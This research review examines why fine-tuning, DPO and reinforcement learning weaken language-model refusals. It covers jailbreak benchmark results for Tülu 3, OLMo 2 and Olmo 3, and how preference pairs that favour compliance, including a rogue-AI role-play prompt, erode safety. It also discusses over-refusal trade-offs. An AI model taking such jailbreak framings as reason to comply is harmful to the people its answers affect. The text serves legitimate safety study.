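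The most direct control, training on the same prompts with refusals as the answers, was inconclusive. If the change from refusing to complying causes the damage, this training should cause none. The attack success rate did fall to zero, but one model refused every harmless test prompt and the other refused 66.5% of them, so the result doesn't show whether selective refusal would have survived.

### How well the explanations fit together

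Wrongly refused prompts cannot account for all of the damage. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused only 2% of the top 100 Alpaca examples chosen by the method from *What is in Your Safe Data?*, yet training on them raised its harmfulness score to the 1.59 mentioned earlier. Training on the team's own reworded prompts, 34.2% of which the model initially refused, raised the score to 2.82. Training a model to answer prompts it would have refused appears especially damaging, but training on lists and arithmetic problems can weaken refusals even if the model would have answered them anyway.

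An example may do damage by making compliance more likely relative to refusal, even if the model would have answered that prompt anyway. This broader version of the idea fits more of the evidence. It would explain why gradient similarity worked only when examples were compared with both harmful and safe answers. SQSD also lost its steady ordering when the researchers removed either of its two directions. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift the model's representations along a "compliance direction". Training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples left models safer than before fine-tuning.

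Two results fit less well. Reddy and colleagues' filter compared examples only with unsafe answers, yet it beat a filter that used both unsafe and safe answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared weight changes directly and found that those from their damaging prompts were only slightly more similar to those from harmful training than the changes from ordinary Alpaca prompts were. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity to one harmful dataset was 0.14 for the damaging prompts and 0.11 for the ordinary ones. The difference was clearer only in a subset of weights chosen because the two kinds of training changed them differently.

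### What this means for reducing over-refusal

Developers who want to reduce over-refusal often train the model on harmless prompts that sound alarming, paired with helpful answers. If the model currently refuses those prompts, the data meet the first condition. If the prompts are also varied, the data may meet the second, because there is no simple pattern to learn. The qualities that make such data useful against over-refusal could therefore also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests.

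Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured a related trade-off in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused and trained it on a mix of harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with answers. When the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, the model refused 99.9% of a set of difficult harmless prompts that looked harmful, and 95.8% of GSM8K math problems. When they replaced the Alpaca data with 248 harmless prompts that closely resembled the harmful ones, the model refused 59.2% of the harmful-looking prompts and 1.0% of the math problems, but the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

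Some of that increase was unavoidable, since a model that refuses arithmetic problems refuses almost indiscriminately. But the trade-off also depended on how closely the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones. With less similar prompts, the ASR was about 4%, but the model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary requests, compared with 21% for the matched prompts. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, switching from Alpaca to the matched prompts raised the ASR from 8.2% to 25.3%.

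Including refusals of harmful requests in the training data, as Tülu 3 does, probably limits the damage, because the model then has to learn which alarming prompts are actually harmful. Wang, Hu and colleagues used no such refusals, so their results are closer to a worst case than to what a carefully designed over-refusal dataset would produce.

Mixing in ordinary data is less dependable. When reworded prompts made up half or less of a 1,000-example set, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an ASR of 11% to 15%, compared with 94% when they made up the whole set. But when 1,000 chat summaries were added to the full 1,000 reworded prompts, the ASR was still 86%. A small share of over-refusal data in a large mixture may do little harm, but a separate final stage devoted to it would be riskier.

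## At which stage do refusal scores fall in fully open training recipes?

In fully open training recipes, refusal scores usually fall most during direct preference optimization (DPO), the stage between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. Most of the drop comes from jailbreak prompts. The models still refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, and they wrongly refuse fewer harmless ones. The exception is models that write a reasoning trace before answering, whose refusal scores rise after SFT.

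The evidence comes from three generations of models from the Allen Institute for AI: Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2, which applies the Tülu 3 recipe to different base models. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers fine-tuned a finished chat model on one small dataset. The institute instead ran complete post-training, included safety data and tracked safety scores, so its runs are closer to what happens in practice.

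### Scores after each stage

All three projects use the same six tests. They include HarmBench's plain requests, the Do Anything Now jailbreaks and XSTest, which also checks for over-refusal. JailbreakTrigger has 400 prompts built with 13 jailbreak methods. WildJailbreak has 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and a much smaller set of harmless prompts in the same style. WildGuardTest contains harmful prompts from several sources, and many of these prompts are disguised.

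Each cell in the table gives a model's scores after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and higher scores are safer. B stands for billions of parameters. Each Olmo 3 average is the mean of the model's scores on the six tests, with harmful and harmless WildJailbreak prompts weighted equally. A dash marks a model with an average but no breakdown by test.

| Model | Average of six tests | HarmBench | Do Anything Now |
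|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 98.4 → 94.4 → 94.7 | 88.3 → 69.7 → 62.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 98.8 → 97.8 → 97.8 | 93.7 → 69.0 → 67.7 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 1B | 93.2 → 89.9 → 87.6 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 → 93.7 → 93.3 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.3 → 90.3 → 89.7 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 → 91.9 → 85.9 | – | – |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 → 90.0 → 87.6 | 87.7 → 94.3 → 94.9 | 90.0 → 82.9 → 75.2 |
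| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 → 89.0 → 89.5 | 90.5 → 93.9 → 96.0 | 93.6 → 84.9 → 85.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 67.8 → 72.7 → 75.4 | 19.3 → 19.6 → 23.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.9 → 65.3 → 68.8 | 66.5 → 69.7 → 73.5 | 16.7 → 15.6 → 20.2 |

Comparing stages within a row is safer than comparing families, because the families were evaluated differently. Lambert and colleagues had the model choose the most probable next token at every step, while Ettinger and colleagues sampled replies at random and averaged three runs. On HarmBench, the Tülu 3 score is the share of requests that the model refused, while the Olmo 3 score is the share of replies that the WildGuard classifier labeled safe, which can include replies that are not refusals.

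Nine of the eleven models answer without a reasoning trace. On average, these nine lost 2.9 points during DPO and 1.4 points during reinforcement learning, and seven of them lost more during DPO.

OLMo 2 32B is the clearest exception. It lost 1.9 points during DPO and then 6.0 during reinforcement learning, nearly half of the nine models' combined loss at that stage. The training algorithm may partly explain this. Walsh and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B models with PPO, which compares each attempt with a second network's prediction of the reward. They trained the 1B and 32B models with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same prompt with one another. The two GRPO models lost 2.3 and 6.0 points, while the two PPO models lost 0.4 and 0.6. However, the two pairs also had slightly different SFT data, and four models are too few to show whether the algorithm caused the difference.

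The amount of reinforcement learning doesn't explain the difference. The 13B model went through three rounds of it and still lost only 0.6 points.

Safety scores do not fall in proportion to the gains in chat performance from preference training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. During direct preference optimization (DPO), OLMo 2 32B gained 27 points on this test and lost 1.9 on safety, while Tülu 3 8B gained 21 points and lost 5.9.

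### Most of the loss is on jailbreaks

The Do Anything Now test accounts for just over half of the drop in the average during DPO for Tülu 3 8B, and about three quarters for the 70B model. JailbreakTrigger accounts for most of the rest, falling from about 95 to 87 at both sizes. WildGuardTest stays within a point of 99 throughout.

The Do Anything Now test has only 300 prompts, so small changes in its score mean little. The 70B model's score fell from 69.0 to 67.7 during reinforcement learning, a difference of four replies. During DPO it fell by 74 replies, which is far too many to be chance.

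Even on HarmBench, the small loss varies by topic, as Lambert and colleagues show for the 8B model. Its refusal rate for misinformation requests fell from 100% after SFT to 85.2% after DPO and 79.6% after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, its refusal rate for requests about illegal activities rose from 96.2% to 100%, and it refused every request involving harassment or copyright at all three checkpoints. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in their fine-tuning experiments, where political campaigning was among the topics that lost the most refusals.

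WildJailbreak shows the trade-off with over-refusal more clearly, because Ettinger and colleagues report results for its harmful and harmless prompts separately. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B refused 80.9% of the harmful prompts after SFT, 72.5% after DPO and 69.1% after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 88.1% to 96.4% and then 98.0%. During DPO, correct refusals and over-refusals each fell by about eight percentage points.

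The trade-off was much worse for Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B. During DPO, its refusals of disguised harmful prompts fell from 83.5% to 51.5%, while the share of harmless prompts that it answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. Reinforcement learning brought refusals of the harmful prompts back up to 60.5% and lowered the share of harmless prompts answered only slightly, to 98.8%.

An average can hide this kind of trade-off. The 7B Instruct model's six-test average rises slightly during DPO, even though the model refuses fewer jailbreaks. The two changes on WildJailbreak cancel out, and a higher HarmBench score offsets a lower one on Do Anything Now.

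The models may have replaced some refusals with vague or useless replies rather than harmful ones. StrongReject, which Ettinger and colleagues did not use during development, helps check this because a separate classifier grades how harmful each reply is. It has about 2,300 prompts, most of which use one of 37 jailbreak techniques. For Instruct 7B, the safety score fell from 93.5 to 89.2 during DPO and to 88.1 after reinforcement learning. For the 32B model, it fell from 95.5 to 89.3 during DPO, then rose to 91.7 after reinforcement learning.

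At least some of the lost refusals were therefore replaced by harmful content. During DPO, though, the 32B model lost only about 6 points on StrongReject, compared with 32 on WildJailbreak. Besides the difference in scoring, the gap may reflect SFT data that prepared the models especially well for WildJailbreak. The Tülu 3 team took safety examples from the training portions of WildJailbreak and WildGuard, after removing examples that overlapped with the tests. Training on prompts in the same style probably inflated the models' WildJailbreak scores before DPO, so those scores had further to fall.

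*How I Aligned Your Model* independently tested the finished Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct model and found the same gap between plain and disguised requests. The model gave no unsafe answers to 200 plain English requests from HarmBench, but it answered 16.6% of requests that were disguised with jailbreaks and also adapted to other languages and cultures. Language probably accounts for part of the gap, because the model also answered 13.7% of the plain requests when they were translated.

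### What the training data contained

Safety and non-compliance datasets supplied about 12% of the SFT prompts for Tülu 3. OLMo 2 used almost the same mixture. Ettinger and colleagues list the same three safety sources for the Olmo 3 Think models: CoCoNot, WildGuard and WildJailbreak. After filtering, these contain about 90,000 examples, or roughly 3% of the collection.

Ordinary chat data can lower safety scores even during SFT. When Lambert and colleagues left out WildChat, a set of 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, the 8B model's average safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2. That difference is larger than the model's later drop in safety score from reinforcement learning.

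The DPO stages also trained for more than helpfulness. About 63,700 of the 425,000 prompts on Tülu 3's DPO list come from the safety and non-compliance datasets, though not all of them went into the final mix for each model size. In the 8B mix, the safety prompts are among the SFT prompts reused in about 116,000 of the 271,000 pairs. Another 96,000 pairs train the model to follow exact instructions, and the rest come from general chat. OLMo 2 has a similar mix, with 117,000 reused SFT prompts that probably include some safety prompts. The preference mix for Olmo 3 Instruct also included a safety category.

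Refusals therefore weakened most in a stage whose training data included safety prompts. These prompts protect refusals only when the preferred answer is a refusal, but the judge that rated answers for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 did not score them for harmlessness.

OLMo 2 reused Tülu 3's mathematics problems and checkable instructions for reinforcement learning, the only stage in either recipe with no safety prompts. Six of the seven models lost 0.4 to 6.0 points during this stage, and the seventh, Tülu 3 405B, gained 1.2. The median change was a loss of 0.7 points. These results suggest that training only for helpfulness on checkable tasks usually weakens refusals a little, at least when the training is short and includes a KL penalty.

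The effect may be small partly because this stage changes the model very little. Lambert and colleagues were surprised by how close the 70B model stayed to its starting point during reinforcement learning, and they suspect the low learning rate was the cause. The 70B model's safety average fell by 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 for the 8B model.

Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 is harder to classify because it covered general chat as well as mathematics, code and following exact instructions. It used about 105,000 prompts for the Think models and 172,000 for Instruct 7B. A program can't check a chat reply, so a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. The judge's instructions mention helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and creativity, but not harm. The judge would probably still reward a refusal if the reference answer was one. So the 32B Instruct model's recovery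 at this stage doesn't show that practice on checkable tasks strengthens refusals.

### Why developers accept the loss

Safety had little influence on many of the choices that shaped these stages. Lambert and colleagues chose their preference mix mainly by the average score across all their development tests. For the 8B model, safety is one of twelve scores in that average. The 5.9-point drop in safety during DPO therefore lowered the average by about half a point, while the gain on AlpacaEval alone raised it by nearly two points. The average rose from 60.6 to 64.7.

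During reinforcement learning, the team tested the 8B model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best combined results on competition mathematics and instruction-following, so stronger refusals would have given a checkpoint no advantage. Ettinger and colleagues also tried leaving out each category of preference prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, including safety, but compared the resulting models on nine benchmarks, none of which measures refusals.

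The developers weren't necessarily careless, since the finished Tülu 3 8B still had a safety average of 85.5, about ten points above Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But when a team chooses checkpoints by overall performance, the model can lose many of its jailbreak refusals with little change in the main score.

### Thinking models move the other way

Olmo 3 Think models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues removed the trace before scoring, so the scores cover only the final answer. The 7B version refused 23.4% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts after SFT, 27.5% after DPO and 39.0% after reinforcement learning. Its scores on JailbreakTrigger and StrongReject also rose, and it kept answering about 99% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. This model therefore became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

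The 32B Think model's refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts changed little during DPO, from 17.6% to 17.5%, then rose to 25.6% during reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version with more reinforcement learning, reached 71.7%. This jump is large enough to raise questions about what the tests measure.

Both Think models refused few jailbreaks after SFT. The 7B version refused 19.3% of the Do Anything Now prompts, compared with 90.0% for Instruct 7B, and even after its later gains it refused far fewer jailbreaks than the finished Instruct model. The Think models had few jailbreak refusals to lose and almost no over-refusal to correct, so whatever lowered the Instruct models' scores may have had little effect on theirs. The SFT collection included all three safety datasets, so a lack of safety data does not obviously explain the low starting scores. Learning from long reasoning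 traces may have its own effect on refusals.

The training settings also differed. The 7B Instruct model was trained on 260,000 preference pairs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. The 7B Think model was trained on 150,000 pairs at a learning rate about twelve times lower, so DPO probably changed it much less.

But learning rate can't explain all the differences. Walsh and colleagues used the same rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for OLMo 2 7B, which lost only 0.9 points during DPO, while Tülu 3 8B lost 5.9 points at half that rate. The 7B Think and Instruct models had the same learning rate in reinforcement learning, and the Think model's refusals rose even though it trained for about three times as many steps (1,400 compared with 450).

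### What these results leave open

Every stage changes several things at once, including the data, the training method, the learning rate and the number of updates, so a larger drop during DPO could come from learning by comparison, the particular answers in the pairs, or larger changes to the weights.

The order of the stages also complicates the comparison. DPO always comes directly after the stage with the most safety data, when refusal scores are near their peak, and reinforcement learning starts from the scores that remain after DPO. Lambert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning directly from an SFT checkpoint. The model eventually earned the same rewards on grade-school mathematics, but it moved farther from its starting point than a model trained with reinforcement learning after DPO. Reinforcement learning might therefore weaken refusals more if it came directly after SFT.

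The eleven models also come from one institute, share much of their safety data and use closely related recipes, so they are not independent tests. Another developer's preference data could have a different effect.

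## Why does preference training make models comply more?

Preference training makes models comply more mainly because, in some of the training pairs, the chosen answer carries out a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses it. In two studies, removing 5% to 8% of the training pairs prevented most or all of the rise in harmful answers. Preference training strengthens refusals when the labels are reversed, so the method itself does not favor compliance.

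### How one pair changes the model

For each pair, DPO calculates a loss, and training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss:

Loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log [πθ(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [πθ(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

- x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ is the rejected answer.
- πθ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives answer y to prompt x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
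- β is a positive number, commonly 0.1, that controls how far the model can move from the reference model. A lower β allows more movement.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Δ measures how much training has raised the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one. It starts at 0 because the two models are identical before training, and the loss falls as Δ grows.

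Consider a request from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a study by a company that develops tools for examining the inner workings of models. The request is to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. Suppose the chosen answer is the message and the rejected answer is a refusal. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model can give only these two answers and refuses 99% of the time before DPO. With β at 0.1, training on this pair has the following effect:

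| Δ | Model complies | Model refuses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 17% | 83% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 80% | 20% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.31 |

The loss is well above zero even when the model almost always complies, so training on this pair would keep pushing the model toward compliance. If the refusal were the chosen answer, a Δ of 3 would instead cut compliance from 1% to 0.05%.

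The loss has no term for harm, so whether a pair pushes the model toward complying or refusing depends entirely on which answer is labeled "chosen". Every pair also starts with the same loss, however likely the model already is to refuse, so the loss gives no extra protection to a nearly certain refusal. In a real run, hundreds of thousands of other pairs affect the same weights, and some of them favor refusing, so what the model learns depends on the balance between pairs that favor refusing and pairs that favor complying.

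### How complying answers get chosen

Developers can end up with such pairs without intending to. For OLMo 2, as for Tülu 3, GPT-4o graded several answers to each prompt on criteria that did not include harmlessness. The top answer became the chosen one, and a random pick from the rest became the rejected one. The answers came from a pool of 20 models.

One permissive model in the pool can turn a request that most models refuse into a training example that favors compliance. Suppose four models answer a harmful request and three refuse. A refusal can score well for honesty, but it usually scores badly for helpfulness and following instructions, so the one complying answer is likely to be preferred. The rejected answer must then be a refusal. If all four models refuse, the preferred and rejected answers are both refusals, and training on that pair has little effect on whether the trained model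 refuses.

A label also doesn't record why an answer won. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026), Goodfire's second study, treats each label as reflecting several qualities at once. The chosen answers may be more accurate, but they may also be longer, more heavily formatted or more compliant. DPO can lower the loss by strengthening any of these differences, including ones the developer never meant to reward.

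### Tracing compliance to particular pairs

Goodfire compared OLMo 2 7B before DPO (the SFT checkpoint) and after it on harmful requests that came with a harmless instruction about length, tone or format. One request concerned a competitor and included a word limit. Without the limit, both checkpoints refused every time. With it, the SFT checkpoint still always refused, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Testing only plain harmful requests would not have shown this effect, which was even stronger in OLMo 2 32B.

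To find the pairs responsible, Goodfire used the model's internal representations, also called activations:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the DPO checkpoint answered only when a formatting instruction was present, and that the SFT checkpoint always refused.
2. For each request, they passed both checkpoints' replies through the SFT model and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the complying reply. The mean of these 150 differences gave one direction, which they call a probe.
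3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's, then ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched the probe.

In most of the top-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful, the chosen answer complied, and the rejected one refused. These prompts often included detailed instructions on tone and format. The pattern fits how GPT-4o graded the answers, since an answer that follows such instructions has an obvious advantage over a refusal.

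Goodfire then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint with altered data and tested the results on 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63% compared with ordinary DPO. Keeping those pairs but swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Given the DPO loss, swapping should have a larger effect, because removing a pair only takes away a push toward compliance, while swapping its labels replaces that push with one toward refusal.

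A third approach, which dropped every pair containing an answer from any of four source models, cut the rate by 84%. This figure is less informative about individual pairs because the approach would discard more than a third of the data if all 20 models contributed equally. It is also the best result from the four ways Goodfire tried of choosing which models to drop.

The side effects were small. Both removing and swapping pairs slightly increased over-refusal, and swapping slightly lowered scores on grade-school mathematics.

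These results come from a narrow test. Goodfire discovered the behavior in prompts with a formatting instruction added at the end, often in parentheses, and the 120 test prompts follow the same pattern. Goodfire found a similar jump in harmful answers on a set of more natural prompts, but used only ten prompts to check whether the repair carried over to other kinds of instructions.

Many of the top-ranked pairs are also less dangerous than the word "harmful" suggests. One prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and several ask for crude sexual comedy about fictional characters. Yet a prompt at the other end of the ranking, where the chosen answer refuses, asks for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The dataset therefore has no consistent line between what to answer and what to refuse.

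Goodfire also found a cluster of preference pairs in which the chosen answer refused a harmful request. These pairs were matched to test requests that the model had nevertheless started to answer. Preference data can include many examples of refusals and still make a model more compliant overall.

### Predicting the loss before training

Bhalla and colleagues tried to identify such effects before training. They studied Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 Instruct. A judge model labeled some of the pairs. Others came from delta learning, which takes the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. If the stronger model complies with a request and the weaker one refuses, the pair favors compliance.

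Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. A feature often responds to one recognizable concept, such as a religious topic or the stock wording of a refusal. They grouped about 65,000 features into 814 clusters and measured whether each cluster was more active in the chosen or the rejected answers. If refusal features are more common in the rejected answers to a certain kind of prompt, the method predicts that DPO will make the model refuse those prompts less often.

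To check the predictions, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes between clusters (R² = 0.9). For changes specific to one kind of prompt, R² was 0.58. Both figures concern shifts in internal features on prompts from Dolci, so they do not show that the method can forecast an attack success rate on new prompts.

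The analysis found preference pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests. In many of them, a fictional setting serves as the excuse, according to a summary of the study in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026). One prompt describes a world without real-world ethics and tells the model to play a rogue AI that finds a dealer in some unnamed substance. The chosen answer goes along with the request, and the rejected one refuses. The model refused to describe an illegal handgun modification for a supposed thriller before DPO, but tried to comply afterward.

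Bhalla and colleagues then tested whether such pairs cause the loss of refusals. They scored each answer by its strongest activation along the SFT model's refusal direction, which they found by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. They removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored highest relative to the chosen one, and repeated DPO.

Each cell in the table gives the figures after SFT, after ordinary DPO and after DPO without those pairs, in that order. The ASR is an average over several safety tests, most of which use jailbreaks. Accuracy is an average over 17 tests, mainly of reasoning and mathematics. The harmless prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks. The 70B model used Tülu 3's preference data, and the others used Dolci.

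| Model | ASR | Harmless prompts answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% → 21.7% → 15.6% | 88.8% → 98.8% → 96.0% | 40.4% → 43.4% → 42.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% → 13.2% → 5.8% | 89.6% → 98.0% → 93.2% | 54.1% → 62.9% → 63.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% → 14.3% → 5.1% | 90.0% → 100% → 97.6% | 58.8% → 69.8% → 68.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% → 19.7% → 5.0% | 88.4% → 97.6% → 94.0% | 50.7% → 62.3% → 62.2% |

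Ordinary DPO raised the ASR of all four models, although the increase for Olmo 3 7B was only 1.2 points. DPO without the flagged pairs lowered every model's ASR, by amounts that ranged from slight to substantial. Each model also answered more harmless prompts than before DPO and kept at least four fifths of the accuracy gain from ordinary DPO. Most of the benefit of preference training therefore did not depend on the pairs that weakened the models' refusals.

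Bhalla and colleagues do not compare these runs with ones that left out a random 5%. For the two smaller models, they tried several filtering settings and reported the best. They tried only one for the 32B and 70B models, so picking the best setting can't explain those results.

They also tried keeping every pair and adding a term to the loss:

Loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, scaled to a common range, and λ is a negative number. When the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses, the added term is positive, so the loss is small from the start and the pair has little effect. For example, if λ is −2 and the scores differ by 2, the initial push toward compliance is about 4% as strong as usual. When the chosen answer refuses, the added term is negative and strengthens the push toward refusal.

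This change lowered the ASR to between 0.3% and 4.0%, but three of the four models then answered fewer harmless prompts than before DPO. Removing pairs gave a better balance, at least at the settings Bhalla and colleagues report.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings because it is building the method into Silico, a product it sells to developers. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Dolci and Olmo, accepts in its own account that Goodfire traced part of the safety loss to Dolci's pairs. This is some evidence for the finding, since it exposes a flaw in Ai2's data. But Ai2 describes Goodfire's experiments without repeating them, and it presents them as an example of what its open releases make possible. Both Goodfire studies also used preference data only from Ai2.

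### When removing data does not help

In a 2026 report on the AI Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee found that removing training examples usually failed to remove a behavior. They studied SFT rather than DPO, using LoRA to train the Olmo 3 7B base model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think. They tried to remove seven behaviors, including bold formatting, telling users that their feelings are valid, a liberal lean and refusing harmful requests.

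For each behavior, the researchers ranked the examples with several methods, including a probe, a judge model and a technique adapted from Goodfire's. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after random removal. For most behaviors, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such wording less often. Deleting all the bold markers from the training data did not make bold answers less common either.

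The ranking methods did help in another experiment. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more broadly, with 6,000 ordinary ones. A model trained on the full mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples lowered this to 13.9%, while removing the 6,000 that the judge model ranked highest lowered it to zero.

Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had learned most of the seven behaviors before SFT, as parts of an assistant persona. Almost any assistant data could then bring out the whole persona, so no small group of examples would be responsible for the behaviors. Training only on coding problems brought out most of them, which supports this explanation.

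Refusal was the main exception. Training on coding problems did not increase it, and removing the examples that the probe or the judge model ranked highest reduced it. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of those examples to the coding data, the model began to refuse. They got fewer refusals by removing examples of refusing, which supports Goodfire's finding that removing examples of complying led to more refusals.

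Goodfire's attempts to change other behaviors had mixed results. Bhalla and colleagues brought formatting habits such as bold text back to roughly their pre-DPO levels, either by leaving individual words and symbols out of the training or by adding a term to the loss. They also greatly reduced habits they had deliberately added to the data, such as constant mentions of goblins. They had less success with four behaviors that appear only with particular kinds of prompt. For example, after DPO on Dolci, Llama 3.1 8B produced 412 web links in answer to 100 questions on sensitive topics, up from 37, and nearly all the links the researchers inspected were invented. Removing pairs whose chosen answers contained links lowered the number only to 354. Filtering seems to work when a behavior depends on a recognizable set of examples, and refusal appears to be one such behavior.

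However, Rosser and Lee's experiment was small, and only 49% of their model's replies were usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 Think SFT checkpoint. They also did not test DPO, which gives a more direct signal about what to change because each pair contrasts two answers to the same prompt.

### A case where safety training lasted

Preference training for helpfulness does not always undo earlier safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first on safety and then on helpfulness. The models worked as agents on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates tools such as medical records or a file system. A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

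Plaut measured how much of the safety training lasted with this formula:

Persistence = [Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

Safety(S) is the average safety score after safety training alone, Safety(H) is the score after helpfulness training alone, and Safety(S,H) is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If these scores were 2.50, 1.50 and 2.34, persistence would be (2.34 − 1.50) / (2.50 − 1.50), or 84%. A value of 0% would mean the model ended up no safer than one trained only on helpfulness.

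The actual average was also 84% at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. When safety training came second instead, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained on average.

The reference model in the loss does not explain why safety lasted. In the second stage, the reference was the safety-trained model, which would somewhat limit changes in the scores. But the first stage also had a reference model in its loss, and the models changed much more in that stage.

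A better explanation is that safety on these tasks rarely means refusing. Most of the requests are legitimate, and the danger is in how the agent carries them out. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, Qwen2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After the training, it asked the user to confirm the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

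Plaut gives the typical scores for different kinds of behavior:

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

A model therefore loses little or no helpfulness by acting carefully, but loses all of it by refusing. Plaut probably widened this difference by keeping only training pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. A reckless success scores only 1 point higher for helpfulness than a careful question, so such a pair would usually not qualify, whereas a pair that favored success over a refusal would. The helpfulness data would then contain many examples that discourage refusing but few that discourage being careful. In Goodfire's studies, the damaging pairs compared compliance directly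 with refusal.

The models' scores before any of this training also suggest that the two skills are separate. Developers had already given all four models safety training, but the models averaged only about 1.4 to 1.7 out of 3 for safety on ToolEmu. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of checking what the user wanted. Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests apparently does little to make an agent careful with legitimate ones, so if one skill persists, that is weak evidence that the other does too.

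Plaut does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the helpfulness training was too ineffective to undo much. The experiments also covered only one benchmark, and they all used LoRA because full training needed more memory than was available.

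## Does reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks weaken refusals?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics or code usually weakens refusals a little, much less than SFT does. In the most direct before-and-after tests, the share of harmful prompts to which chat models gave harmful answers rose by about 1 to 4 percentage points. Refusals weakened more when models wrote their own training problems or learned to use a search engine.

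### What the reward can do to a refusal

RLVR adjusts a model's weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

Objective = E[f(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

As in the DPO loss, x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and a lower β lets the two move further apart. The other terms are new:

- f(x, y) is the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
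- E is the average over training prompts and the model's own answers.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the model's own answers. It is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart.

If a model could give any probability to any answer, the best solution would be:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(f(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward / β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. It follows from rewriting the objective for one prompt as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*.

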